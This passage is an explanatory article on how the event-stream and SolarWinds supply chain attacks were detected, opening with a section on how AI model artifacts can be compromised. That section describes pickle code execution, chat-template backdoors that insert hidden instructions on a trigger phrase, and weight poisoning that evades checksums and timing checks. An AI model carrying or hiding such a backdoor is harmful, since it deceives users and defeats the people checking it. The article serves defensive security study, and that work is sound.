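# How software supply chain compromises were detected, and what could reveal a compromised AI model

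## Dwell time, detection channels and the parts of a model

A software supply chain compromise is tampering with software before it reaches users through a source they trust. Without doing anything careless, users install the attacker's addition along with a program or update from the usual place. Unintended side effects, such as a stray warning message or a slow login, revealed four well-known compromises: event-stream (2018), SolarWinds (2020), Codecov (2021) and xz utils (2024). People now download AI models much as they download other software, and an attacker can tamper with a model too. Would a tampered model have side effects that anyone could notice, and if not, how long could it stay in use?

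Definitions of a software supply chain attack vary. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an intruder who enters a software vendor's network and alters the product before the vendor sends it out. It also lists malicious code in free public code libraries as a common technique, which doesn't require breaking into a vendor's network. The wider definition covers both of these, as well as attacks on AI models.

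### How software reaches its users

Programmers usually build on packages, pieces of code that other people have written for common jobs such as fetching a web page or reading a date. The packages a program needs are its dependencies. Many packages have dependencies of their own, so a single installation can bring in hundreds of packages by authors the user has never heard of. The person who looks after a package, often an unpaid volunteer, is its maintainer. To release a new version, the maintainer runs a build, which turns source code into an artifact, the file or files that users download and run. The maintainer then publishes the artifact to a registry, a public store from which other people's computers fetch packages by name. npm, the JavaScript registry, holds over 3.57 million packages and serves 7.09 billion downloads a week, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*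 (2026).

Users trust a package by its name, even though the software behind the name changes. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of a security framework for software artifacts, describes a registry as essentially a lookup table in which the package name stays the same and the artifact it points to changes with each release. Anyone who can change the entry, for instance with a maintainer's stolen password, can reach every user who updates. Many projects use tools that fetch new releases automatically. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, malicious releases can enter other people's builds within minutes, before a human or a scanner has looked at them. One malicious release can affect many projects. Google puts the downloads of axios, a popular JavaScript package, at over 100 million a week, and tens of thousands of other packages depend on it.

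Attackers can tamper at any link of this chain, and SLSA's *Supply chain threats* places the known cases at different links: SolarWinds in the build, Codecov in the publication of the finished file, and event-stream in a dependency. Where they tamper affects what evidence exists. In principle, anyone who reads public source code can find a malicious change to it. An attacker who controls the build leaves the source clean, and the vendor then signs and ships the tampered artifact as its own. If an attacker swaps the file after the build, somebody can detect the swap by comparing what the maintainer made with what users receive.

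### Points on the clock

Six moments matter in the history of a compromise. The dates below are from an invented case in which an attacker steals the password of someone who maintains a small photo-resizing package.

| Point | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First access | The attacker gets into an account or system from which to tamper | 1 March |
| Release | Users can first download the compromised artifact | 20 March |
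| First anomaly | Someone notices the earliest recorded sign of the compromise, whether or not they understand it | 2 April: a user asks why the package contacts an unfamiliar address |
| Identification | Someone establishes that the artifact is malicious | 19 April |
| Removal | The registry stops distributing the artifact | 20 April |
| Public disclosure | Someone tells the public | 24 April |

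This compromise went undetected for 49 days counting from first access to identification, 30 days counting from release to identification, or 13 days if the user's puzzled question is treated as the moment of detection. Any of these figures could be published as the incident's "dwell time".

Unless stated otherwise, dwell time here means the time from the release of a compromised artifact to its identification as malicious, which is 30 days for the photograph package. It starts at release because the attacker has no victims among the package's users before then, and it ends at identification because until then nobody has good reason to pull the artifact. The 17 days between the first anomaly and identification deserve separate attention because someone already had the evidence.

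The term comes from the investigation of break-ins, where dwell time is measured separately for each victim. Google, which owns the security firm Mandiant, defines it as the period an attacker is on a system from compromise to detection. A company that installed the photograph package on 12 April would count seven days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage cases. According to SecurityWeek, the median in 2015 was 146 days. These figures cover targeted intrusions of every sort, so they give a rough sense of scale but can't be compared directly with the time a bad package spends on a registry.

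Some of the dates are hard to establish. Mandiant found that intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of first access was often gone before anyone looked for it. Registries also delete evidence when they remove malicious releases. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases in total. The registries no longer served those releases, so the paper took removal times from advisories and post-mortems and marked the values that were inferred.

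Short dwell times also need careful interpretation. The programmer William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, a result that *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites in favour of waiting some days before installing any new release. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that these attacks happened while many people were updating right away. If everyone waited, attackers might adapt, and a compromise that someone noticed only by running the software might take longer to find. This objection has force because several detection channels work only if people are using the artifact, so dwell time depends partly on how many do. GitHub's own update tool now waits three days by default, but GitHub concedes that the delay does little against a backdoor that an attacker leaves dormant. Any sample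 of known attacks also omits compromises that nobody has found yet.

### Detection channels

A detection channel is a kind of evidence through which someone can notice a compromise. The cases in software involve seven:

- Processor use and latency: the payload, meaning the part of a compromised artifact that does the harm, needs computing time, so a machine may work harder or respond later than it did before.
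- Network traffic: a payload that steals data or waits for orders has to contact the attacker, and someone may notice the connection.
- Checksums: a checksum is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so a user can compare the value for a download with the one its maintainer published.
- Warnings and crashes: malicious code can contain mistakes or rely on outdated functions, and then it produces error messages that the original program did not.
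- Account alerts: a login from a new device can expose a stolen identity before anyone suspects the software.
- Automated scanning: security companies and registries run programs that search new releases for known malware or suspicious actions.
- Behaviour seen by users: somebody notices that the product itself does the wrong thing.

Most of these depend on knowing what is normal. An extra half-second is suspicious only to someone who knows how long the task used to take, and an odd connection stands out only on a network whose usual traffic someone has studied. Comparing checksums doesn't require this knowledge, but it shows only that files are identical. The Go programming language, for example, has a public checksum database which, as SLSA explains, guarantees that all users receive the same artifact for a given address. If the maintainer's own build was already compromised, they all receive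 the same malicious artifact and every checksum matches. Scanners are limited because malicious and harmless packages call the same operating system functions, so detecting that a package opens a network connection doesn't reveal why it does so.

Victims often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them 34% of the time, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Ransomware accounts for much of that last group, because its operators have to announce themselves to get paid. An attacker who plants malicious code in a popular package for long-term access benefits from staying hidden.

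### What a model artifact contains

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a model into its weights and the code that turns them into answers, and warns that attackers may tamper with either. The model artifact that people download contains the weights; a configuration, which records details such as the number and size of the model's layers; a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) the model operates on; a chat template; and any code needed to load the model.

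The chat template is the least familiar of these. A language model operates on one continuous run of tokens and has no built-in record of who said what, so a small script formats each conversation before the model processes it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, gives a simplified example in *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. The script goes through the messages in order, writing a marker for the speaker's role, the message, and a marker for its end. It can then add a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Some templates now run to 100 lines or more because they also handle tools and retrieved documents. The template language has conditions and loops, so a template can produce different text depending on what the user typed. The template can be in a small separate file or inside the tokenizer's configuration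 file, and AWS accepts both arrangements from customers who bring a model to its cloud, according to *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*.

People who run models on their own machines often get the weights and metadata in a single file, in a format called GGUF. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face as of April 2026. The companies that train models mostly do not make these files. They publish the weights at full precision, and volunteers round the numbers to save memory, repackage the result and upload it under their own accounts. These volunteers do the work of both a build system and a maintainer. Rounding changes the weights, so the original developer's checksum cannot verify the new file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats any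 such transformation as a possible point of attack, and concludes that users should trust an exact artifact with a reproducible history rather than just a model's name.

### Code, instructions and weights

An attacker can compromise a model artifact by adding code that runs when someone loads the model. Python's pickle format, which the widely used PyTorch framework has relied on to save models, allows a file to execute arbitrary code as a program reads it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this risk as well recognised. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) considers an attacker who has no access to the victim's computer or influence over its settings and only publishes a file. The code runs when the victim calls the framework's standard loading function. The malicious model files that security companies have reported on Hugging Face were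 of this type, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls "ordinary code execution hidden in model artifacts". Like other malware, the payload is a program that uses the processor and may contact a server, and an analyst can take it apart and read it.

Metadata can also carry hostile instructions for the model to follow. Fogel and colleagues altered chat templates, leaving the weights unchanged, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message caused the template to insert an extra instruction ahead of the conversation. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker planted and can activate, and the phrase is its trigger. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while accuracy without the trigger showed no measurable loss. The attack does not break out of the templating language or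 run a foreign program on the user's machine, so repairing the software that executes templates would not stop it. The model simply follows an instruction that the user cannot see. But the instruction is text, so a person who extracts the template can read it or compare the template with the developer's original.

The third target is the weights, which an attacker can alter by further training or replace with another set. Microsoft calls the training version model poisoning and describes the result as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose when a trigger phrase appears. In ordinary software, such a rule has to be written in the code as a test, and an analyst who finds the test has found the backdoor. A poisoned model has no such test in its code, because it runs on the same program as a clean model and differs only in its weights.

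Reading a model's weights does little to reveal tampering, as a simplified layer shows. The layer takes a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. The result, *Wx*, goes through a simple fixed function and on to the next layer. Tampering replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where the change Δ*W* may consist of small adjustments to millions of entries. A weight of 0.0131 may become 0.0128, for example. Neither value is suspicious or means anything alone, because any rule the tampering adds exists only in the combined effect of many weights across many layers. An analyst therefore has to run the model, or measure its internal activity while it runs, and judge from the results.

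The same arithmetic removes some of the side effects that exposed software compromises. Multiplying by a table with *m* rows and *n* columns takes *m* × *n* multiplications whatever the entries are, so a poisoned model needs the same computing time for each token as a clean model of the same design. Weights also cannot open a network connection by themselves, although a model connected to a browser or a command line could open one once the trigger appears. An attacker can hide conventional malware in the last digits of the weights, but the malware does nothing until a separate program extracts and runs it, and an analyst can read that program's code.

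A checksum reveals altered weights if the attacker swapped them after the developer published a checksum for the clean file. If the poisoning happened during the developer's own training, the published checksum was computed from the poisoned file and will match it. The remaining evidence is the model's behaviour, but Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a user who never enters the trigger may have nothing unusual to report.

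## event-stream (2018): an unexplained deprecation warning

The malicious code in event-stream was harmless on almost every machine that ran it, because the attacker was targeting users of a single Bitcoin wallet application. People with no connection to that wallet noticed the code through a deprecation warning about an outdated function. Someone worked out what the warning meant about three weeks later, and npm removed the package six days after that.

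### A new maintainer and a new dependency

event-stream is a small JavaScript package for handling data that arrives piece by piece. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it years before the attack. In an interview for Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Tarr said that at the start of September 2018 someone emailed offering to spend a few hours a week on maintenance, and that nobody had offered before. He gave this person, known only by the username right9ctrl, the right to publish new versions. Tarr, posting as dominictarr (2018), in *statement on event-stream compromise*, pointed out that sharing such rights with contributors had been common practice since npm's early days.

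right9ctrl started with harmless work. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), from a company that tracks vulnerable packages, the new maintainer upgraded some dependencies, added examples and released version 3.3.5 on 5 September. On 9 September right9ctrl added a dependency called flatmap-stream and released version 3.3.6. A week later right9ctrl took the dependency out again and released version 4.0.0, so anyone who looked at the newest code found nothing odd. Many projects never moved to 4.0.0, though. Wayne, in *STAMPing on event-stream*, explains that a package called ps-tree accepted only 3.3 releases of event-stream. That is normally a cautious setting, since it lets in bug fixes and keeps out larger changes, but here it meant that ps-tree's users got 3.3.6 and stayed on it.

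On 9 September flatmap-stream was still clean. Snyk and *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) both date the malicious version, 0.1.1, to 5 October, though the paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the day the attack was announced. event-stream 3.3.6 accepted flatmap-stream 0.1.0 or any compatible later version, so once 0.1.1 existed, npm delivered it to people installing event-stream without any further change to event-stream.

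5 October is the better supported date for the release of 0.1.1, and it shortens the dwell time by almost four weeks, but the evidence is not perfect. The timeline in Arvanitis and colleagues follows Snyk's closely, so the two may not be independent. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives only the September date and describes 0.1.1 as the version added that day. According to Wayne, Copay, the targeted wallet, updated its dependencies on 25 September and put out a release on 1 October, which could not have contained code published on 5 October. Copay did confirm to npm that its versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 carried the malicious code, so either a later build picked it up or one of the dates is wrong. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* supports the October date. It lists some projects with the clean 0.1.0 in their lock files, which record the exact versions a project installed, and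 others with 0.1.1. A gap between the two releases would produce this mixture.

### How the payload caused a warning

The first stage of the payload ran whenever a program loaded flatmap-stream. Arvanitis and colleagues took it apart line by line, and it worked like this:

1. It read a set of disguised strings from a file that posed as test data. Two of them were long encrypted blocks containing the rest of the malicious code.
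2. It looked up the description of the project that was running, a line of text that npm makes available to programs it starts. If there was no description, it stopped.
3. It passed the description, as a password, to `crypto.createDecipher`, a decryption function built into Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser.
4. It tried to decrypt the first block and run the result.

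The block decrypted into working code only with the password "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", which was Copay's description. In any other project, the decryption failed. The attacker had wrapped the whole stage in code that caught and discarded errors, so the user's program kept running and showed no error.

But the payload could detect Copay only by trying the password, so it also called `createDecipher` in many other projects, where it had nothing to steal. The developers of Node.js were phasing that function out. Snyk links the change to advice from the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, against the old method of turning a password into a key. Node.js' *Deprecated APIs* distinguishes documentation-only deprecations, which don't affect a running program, from runtime deprecations, which produce a warning when a program uses the function. In Node.js 11, `createDecipher` produced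 such a warning. Because Node.js prints a warning and continues instead of raising an error, the attacker's error-catching instruction didn't suppress it.

CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in an open-source foundation's catalogue of attacks, calls the attacker's use of a deprecated function a small mistake. The attacker used `createDecipher` instead of its replacement, `createDecipheriv`, and a commenter on the original bug report was later amazed that two letters had made the difference. Snyk also thinks the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the deprecation warning. Nobody can test that, and a Copay user whose money was stolen might eventually have started an investigation. Still, the payload had been on npm for more than three weeks before anyone recorded a complaint, and that person was trying out a new version of Node.js.

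### From the warning to the diagnosis

That person was Jayden Seric, a developer who used nodemon, a tool that restarts a program each time its code changes. On 29 October 2018, Seric opened an issue, a public problem report, on nodemon's GitHub page titled *Deprecation warning at start*. He was running nodemon 1.18.5 on Node.js 11.0.0. The warning went away when he started his program without nodemon, so he took it for a fault in nodemon and asked that the tool stop using outdated functions.

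Other users confirmed the warning, and one posted a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to it. The top line pointed to a file in flatmap-stream, and a lower line showed that event-stream had loaded it. nodemon used neither package directly. Lightrun's *Security vulnerability linked to nodemon* shows that nodemon depended on pstree.remy, which depended on ps-tree, which depended on event-stream, which depended on flatmap-stream. A nodemon user had little reason to have heard of flatmap-stream, let alone to know what it should do. Someone who did know might have been suspicious at once because, as Wayne remarks, a library for handling streams has no reason to decrypt anything.

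Copay's developers were less likely to notice the warning. Wayne explains that Copay ran in Electron, a framework that packages JavaScript as a desktop application, and that Electron loads packages in a part of the program whose messages developers see only in a special debugging mode.

On 19 November a user called NewEraCracker opened issues with both event-stream and nodemon. The next day Ayrton Sparling, who posts as FallingSnow, followed the stack trace into flatmap-stream and found what he described as "some very strange code that looked like an obfuscated payload". The file was minified, meaning that a tool had compacted it into a form that is hard to read. Sparling compared it with the readable version and found an extra block of code (the xz utils case also involved a published package that differed from its public source code). He then opened an issue with event-stream, asking Tarr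 why right9ctrl had been given access.

Sparling did not know what the code was for. He spent most of a day trying to decrypt the encrypted blocks and got gibberish. Another user, maths22, eventually decrypted them by trying the descriptions of npm packages as passwords until Copay's worked. The Block's *BitPay wallet vulnerability caused by use of popular JavaScript library* reported that people had flagged the code six days earlier but had only just understood it. The attack was still identified on 20 November, because finding encrypted code hidden in a published file and missing from its source was enough to establish an attack. Nobody needed to know the target to remove the package.

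| Point reached | Days since event-stream added flatmap-stream (9 September) | Days since release of the malicious version (5 October) |
|---|---|---|
| First anomaly: Seric's issue, 29 October | 50 | 24 |
| Identification: Sparling's issue, 20 November | 72 | 46 |
| Removal by npm, 26 November | 78 | 52 |

The dwell time was therefore 46 days, and for 22 of them the evidence was in a public bug report. A longer figure has circulated more widely. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*, published the day after the removal, said the dependency had gone undetected for 2.5 months, which roughly matches the 72 days from 9 September. When Sparling opened his issue, he did not know when 0.1.1 had been published, and he suspected that the attacker had added the malicious code at almost the same time as the dependency.

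Time zones account for some small disagreements over dates. Seric, using Australian time, dates Sparling's discovery to 21 November. Wayne puts the first reports of the warning around 28 October, which may be the date in American time. If both events are dated in Australian time, they were 23 days apart rather than 22.

### Six days to removal

Sparling had addressed Tarr, but Tarr could no longer change the package. He told Changelog that a couple of weeks after handing over event-stream, he had given up his rights to hundreds of old packages, partly for his mental health. He removed himself from event-stream too because it appeared to have an active maintainer. He thought that if he had kept his access, he would have withdrawn the bad version and the affair would have ended in the issue thread. flatmap-stream belonged to a different account, but Tarr could at least have removed event-stream's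 dependency on it. Without his access, right9ctrl controlled event-stream and only npm could overrule that account.

Seric posted an urgent warning on Twitter, which attracted little attention, and the next day he filled in the form on npm's website for reporting security problems. Submitting it led to a "page not found" error. He received no confirmation and saw no way to track his report, so he tweeted at npm but got no direct reply. By then it was 22 November in Australia, and the Thanksgiving holiday was beginning in the United States, where most of npm's staff worked.

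Others had no more success. Wayne, who was not involved and worked from public records, concludes that people had told npm's support staff by 22 November at the latest and probably by 20 November. They wrote to a general support address, which was not the official channel for security matters. When Wayne looked for the official channel, he found contradictory instructions. npm still dealt with event-stream quickly compared with another case Wayne cites, a critical vulnerability in a different package that was reported in August but had no published advisory until November.

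The maintainer of nodemon replied 22 hours after Sparling's discovery and soon released a version without the compromised dependency, so people who updated nodemon had a fix days before npm acted. Most other event-stream users didn't know about the compromise until 26 November, when a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, publicized it. npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 the same day and took control of the event-stream package. Snyk's advisory, *Malicious Package Affecting event-stream package, versions =3.3.6* (2018), records the same delay, with disclosure on 20 November and publication on 26 November.

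npm's account begins on the last of those six days. It states that its security team "was notified" on the morning of 26 November and responded by removing the packages. A tweet from the company had given the same date, and Seric replied that npm had known for a week, which is a slight exaggeration: his own report was about five days old. Within the hour npm's vice president of marketing contacted him privately to ask what had gone wrong, and told him that nobody had been watching the company's Twitter mentions over the holiday weekend. npm then issued a new tweet that left out the date. Both versions can be true if the earlier messages never reached the security team. For anyone installing event-stream that week it made no difference, because npm went on serving the malicious file.

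It is uncertain how many people installed the malicious code. Snyk reported roughly 2 million weekly downloads of event-stream and nearly 8 million downloads of flatmap-stream since September. CNCF estimates more than 12 million compromised downloads, based on about 1.5 million a week. Both totals probably overstate how often the malicious code was downloaded. Snyk's total includes about four weeks in which flatmap-stream was clean, and CNCF counts every download of event-stream as a download of the bad version. The attacker also published flatmap-stream 0.1.2, which, according to Sparling, no longer contained the malicious code. New installations would have received that version once it was out. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly, so 8 million downloads means far fewer than 8 million people.

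Removal from npm did not delete the copies that companies and developers had already stored. Two days later, according to Microsoft's *Blocking malicious event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* (2018), Microsoft blocked flatmap-stream in Azure DevOps, its service for building software, and its Visual Studio Code editor team was blocking extensions that contained the package.

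## SolarWinds (2020): unexplained traffic and an unfamiliar phone

SolarWinds, a software company, sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor the machines on their networks. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, in Orion updates that SolarWinds signed and distributed. About 18,000 customers were affected, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). In April 2021 the US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Between May and October 2020, investigators looked into suspicious activity on Orion servers at three customers but did not realise that the updates were malicious. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December, after checking why one of its employees seemed to have a second phone.

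### The attackers' timeline

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, a post from early 2021, begins with suspicious activity on the company's internal systems in September 2019. The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that seem to have been a test of whether the attackers could insert code into the product. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, called this code innocuous at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The attackers began inserting SUNBURST on 20 February 2020 and removed it from SolarWinds' build environment in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack from FireEye on 12 December.

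SolarWinds has since moved the start of this timeline to January 2019. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said in May 2021 that the attackers had been probing the network since that month, as Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO Attack Began Much Earlier Than Previously Thought* (2021) reported. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), part of a lawsuit in which the US financial regulator accused SolarWinds of misleading investors, describes a login to the company's remote access system with stolen credentials in the same month. It says the attackers may have got in even earlier.

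The complaint contains much of what is publicly known about SolarWinds' internal discussions in 2020, but its allegations were never tested at trial. A court dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). At least one of the complaint's dates looks wrong. It puts the test code in November 2019, but SolarWinds and Mandia both say October, and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has two samples of the modified software from October.

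| Date | Event | Days before 12 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest confirmed access, as revised in 2021 | about 700 |
| September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity in SolarWinds' first timeline | about 465 |
| October 2019 | SolarWinds releases a version with the attackers' test code | about 420 |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers start inserting SUNBURST into Orion builds | 296 |
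| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs the tampered file that FireEye later analysed | 263 |
| Late May 2020 | First anomaly: the US Justice Department notices odd traffic | about 200 |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove SUNBURST from the build environment | about 180 |
| 5 October 2020 | Palo Alto Networks blocks an attack through its own Orion server | 68 |
| 10 November 2020 | FireEye receives an alert about a new phone | 32 |

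The compromise lasted about 465 days from first access in September 2019, and 296 days from the insertion of the backdoor. Dwell time is measured from release, and SolarWinds released the first malicious updates around March 2020, so the dwell time was roughly 260 days, compared with 46 for event-stream. The longer figures measure how long SolarWinds had to notice intruders on its own network. Based on the revised date of first access, it had nearly two years.

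Removing SUNBURST from the build environment in June left less for anyone at SolarWinds to find from that summer on, but it did not protect customers who had already downloaded the backdoor. Unit 42 searched its records of internet lookups and found requests for the domain that the backdoor contacted in every month from April to November, with a peak in July. Unit 42 suggests that organisations were installing the updates gradually.

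### Signing a file after the tampering

Orion updates carried a digital signature, which lets a customer's computer check where a file came from. The vendor holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the vendor computes a hash, a short value that depends on the whole file, and combines it with the secret key. The customer's computer computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If an attacker alters the file on the way, the test fails, and the attacker can't produce a new signature that passes without the secret key.

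The attackers intervened before SolarWinds signed the file. Mandia testified that they modified the build process and left the source code alone. Ramakrishna said at the same hearing that SolarWinds had found the tool responsible, which it calls SUNSPOT, hidden in Orion's automated build process. The build therefore produced an altered file, *f*′, in place of *f*. SolarWinds computed *H*(*f*′) and signed it, and every customer's computer correctly confirmed that the signature matched *f*′. A valid signature establishes that nobody has changed a file since the vendor signed it, which was true here.

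The altered file did not look out of place either. Microsoft described the addition as a few benign-looking lines in a single file. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the backdoor was in a plausibly named section of code inside a genuine Orion component, and that an unrelated inventory routine started it. Someone with the source code could have rebuilt Orion on a clean machine and compared the result with the published file, but customers did not have the source code. Checksums from SolarWinds would have matched the altered file, just as the signature did.

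Senator Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out at the hearing that the operation had exploited the standard security advice to verify updates and apply them as they come out. Following this advice exposed customers to SUNBURST. An organisation that had not updated Orion since 2019 would have avoided it.

### How SUNBURST avoided attention

FireEye's analysis shows how little the backdoor did on most machines:

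1. It stayed inactive for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days.
2. It checked its surroundings, and held back if it found certain security or analysis tools running.
3. It looked up an internet name under one particular domain. The name contained an encoded version of the victim's own network name, so the lookup alone told the attackers who had installed the update.
4. The attackers' reply either shut the backdoor down permanently or directed it to a second server, from which it took orders.
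5. In its exchanges with that server, it imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a normal part of the product's communication with SolarWinds, and it stored what it collected in configuration files that Orion already used.

Because of the delay, a company that ran the update on a test machine for a week would have seen nothing wrong. A three-day wait, like the one GitHub's update tool now applies, would not have helped either. The delay also made the odd traffic harder to connect to the update, which was already two weeks old when the traffic appeared.

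The imitation made the content of the traffic look ordinary, and Orion was a good program to hide in because monitoring software has legitimate reasons to exchange data with many machines. But the backdoor still had to reach a server the attackers controlled, and anyone who kept a list of the addresses an Orion server normally contacted could notice a new one. Destinations were therefore a better clue than content, and the Justice Department noticed an unfamiliar destination.

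But few customers had the chance to notice much. From a sample of lookup data, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers, out of 18,000, had servers that communicated with the attackers' command server. The event-stream payload caused the warnings because it had to try its password in every project to find its few victims. With SUNBURST, the attackers selected the victims themselves after a single lookup, so there was almost nothing further to see on an unselected machine.

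### Three investigations that stopped short

The first known recorded anomaly came about two months after the release. Kim Zetter reported it in Wired in 2023, and *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the main passage. In late May 2020, the Justice Department noticed that a server on which it was trying out Orion was exchanging unusual traffic with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department brought in Mandiant to find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also involved Microsoft. The investigators suspected that attackers had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a vulnerability in Orion, and asked SolarWinds for help. SolarWinds' engineers found no vulnerability in their code. The two sides stopped communicating in July, and the department bought Orion in August.

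If the SEC's account is right, SolarWinds came closer to discovering the compromise than this suggests. The SEC refers to the customer only as a government agency, but testimony it quotes mentions the department by its initials. The SEC alleges that SolarWinds traced the traffic to a part of Orion called the BusinessLayer and found that it was trying to send information about the customer's network to an outside website. FireEye later found SUNBURST in the BusinessLayer's file. By the summer, then, SolarWinds may have known which component was producing the traffic without knowing that someone had altered it.

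In June and July, the security company Volexity was dealing with attackers who had broken into an American think tank for the third time. SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* quotes Volexity's explanation that the infection had probably come from the think tank's SolarWinds server, but that it couldn't tell whether the attackers had used an unknown vulnerability or some other way in. Volexity therefore considered itself "not in a position to report the circumstances" to SolarWinds. It also said, in a passage a reader reproduced under Schneier's post, that the machines had restarted several times before it arrived, which had wiped evidence from their memory.

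The third case occurred on Palo Alto Networks' own network. Unit 42 reports that on 29 September the company's Orion server looked up a name under the attackers' domain. On 5 October the server connected again and downloaded the attackers' next malicious program, which the company's security software blocked. Staff isolated the server, investigated only that server, told SolarWinds, and concluded that this was an isolated incident.

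In a post of early 2021, SolarWinds mentioned two earlier support cases that it believed, with hindsight, might be related to SUNBURST. Both are probably detections already described here. SolarWinds investigated one with the customer and two outside security firms, which fits the Justice Department's work with Mandiant and Microsoft. It dated the other to November. The SEC describes a call on 5 November with a security company whose Orion server had downloaded a malicious file the month before, which fits Palo Alto Networks. The known total is therefore three detections, and SolarWinds had heard about two of them.

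### Why nobody identified the cause

Each of these was a missed detection, in which people noticed a real effect of the compromise, investigated it, and stopped without identifying the artifact as malicious. Roughly 200 of the 260 days of dwell time came after the first of them, so most of the delay was in working out what the evidence meant rather than waiting for it to appear.

Network traffic can show that something is wrong with a machine, but several causes can produce the same traffic. An Orion server would contact a strange address whether attackers had stolen an administrator's password, exploited a bug in Orion or delivered a malicious update. Investigators tried the more common explanations first. Mandia told the senators that a vendor's signed update was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion".

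The favoured explanation also led SolarWinds' engineers to look in the wrong place. They were looking for a vulnerability, an accidental weakness in code the company's own programmers had written. The source code contained no sign of SUNBURST, because the attackers added it during the build. To find it, the engineers would have had to take apart the finished file from the customer's server and check whether SolarWinds had written all the code in it. According to the SEC, the company's head of security considered two possibilities after the Justice Department case: the attackers were already on the customer's network, or they were studying Orion to use it in larger attacks. Neither possibility was quite that SolarWinds itself had shipped the attackers' code.

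Volexity, Palo Alto Networks and the Justice Department's investigators kept separate records, and nobody had information on all three cases. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified that information about attacks is split among different companies and parts of government, and that recognising a pattern depends on having enough of it in one place. The connection was not obvious even within one company. FireEye, which eventually found SUNBURST, owned Mandiant at the time, and Mandiant had helped examine one of the SUNBURST victims six months earlier.

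Exchanging lists of suspicious addresses might not have been enough, because the attackers used separate servers for each victim. Mandia said in KTTZ's *How A Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered The Massive Computer Hack* that FireEye knew of no other incident involving the systems used against it. But each copy of SUNBURST made its initial lookup under the same domain. Two investigators who compared those lookups would have found a match and had reason to ask what else their clients had in common. Unit 42's logs had contained such requests since April, but it had no reason to search for them until FireEye published the domain in December.

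SolarWinds was better placed than anyone else to connect two of the cases. The SEC alleges that its employees noticed the resemblance in October and November, because the BusinessLayer had contacted outside websites in both. It also alleges that when the security company asked on 5 November whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave like this before, an employee said no and then messaged a colleague that he had lied. SolarWinds' incident response plan gave higher scores to incidents that could affect several customers, and it required staff to inform the chief executive of higher-scoring incidents. According to the SEC, staff gave both incidents the lowest score, zero, and treated the second as affecting a single customer.

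The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. SolarWinds was handling many ordinary security flaws in Orion that year, and one of the customers involved, a security company, had the malicious download and still thought the case was isolated. Two weak reports among many thousands of customers are easy to misjudge. But both reports described similar unusual behaviour by the same component, which is stronger evidence than two vague complaints would have been. If the SEC is right, the employees had already recognised the similarity.

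Mandia proposed that companies responding to break-ins should report what they see to one government agency, quickly and in confidence, before they finish investigating. The timing matters because a system that accepted only explained incidents would have missed the break-in Volexity investigated. Volexity couldn't explain how it happened, so it didn't tell SolarWinds about its suspicion.

### The second phone

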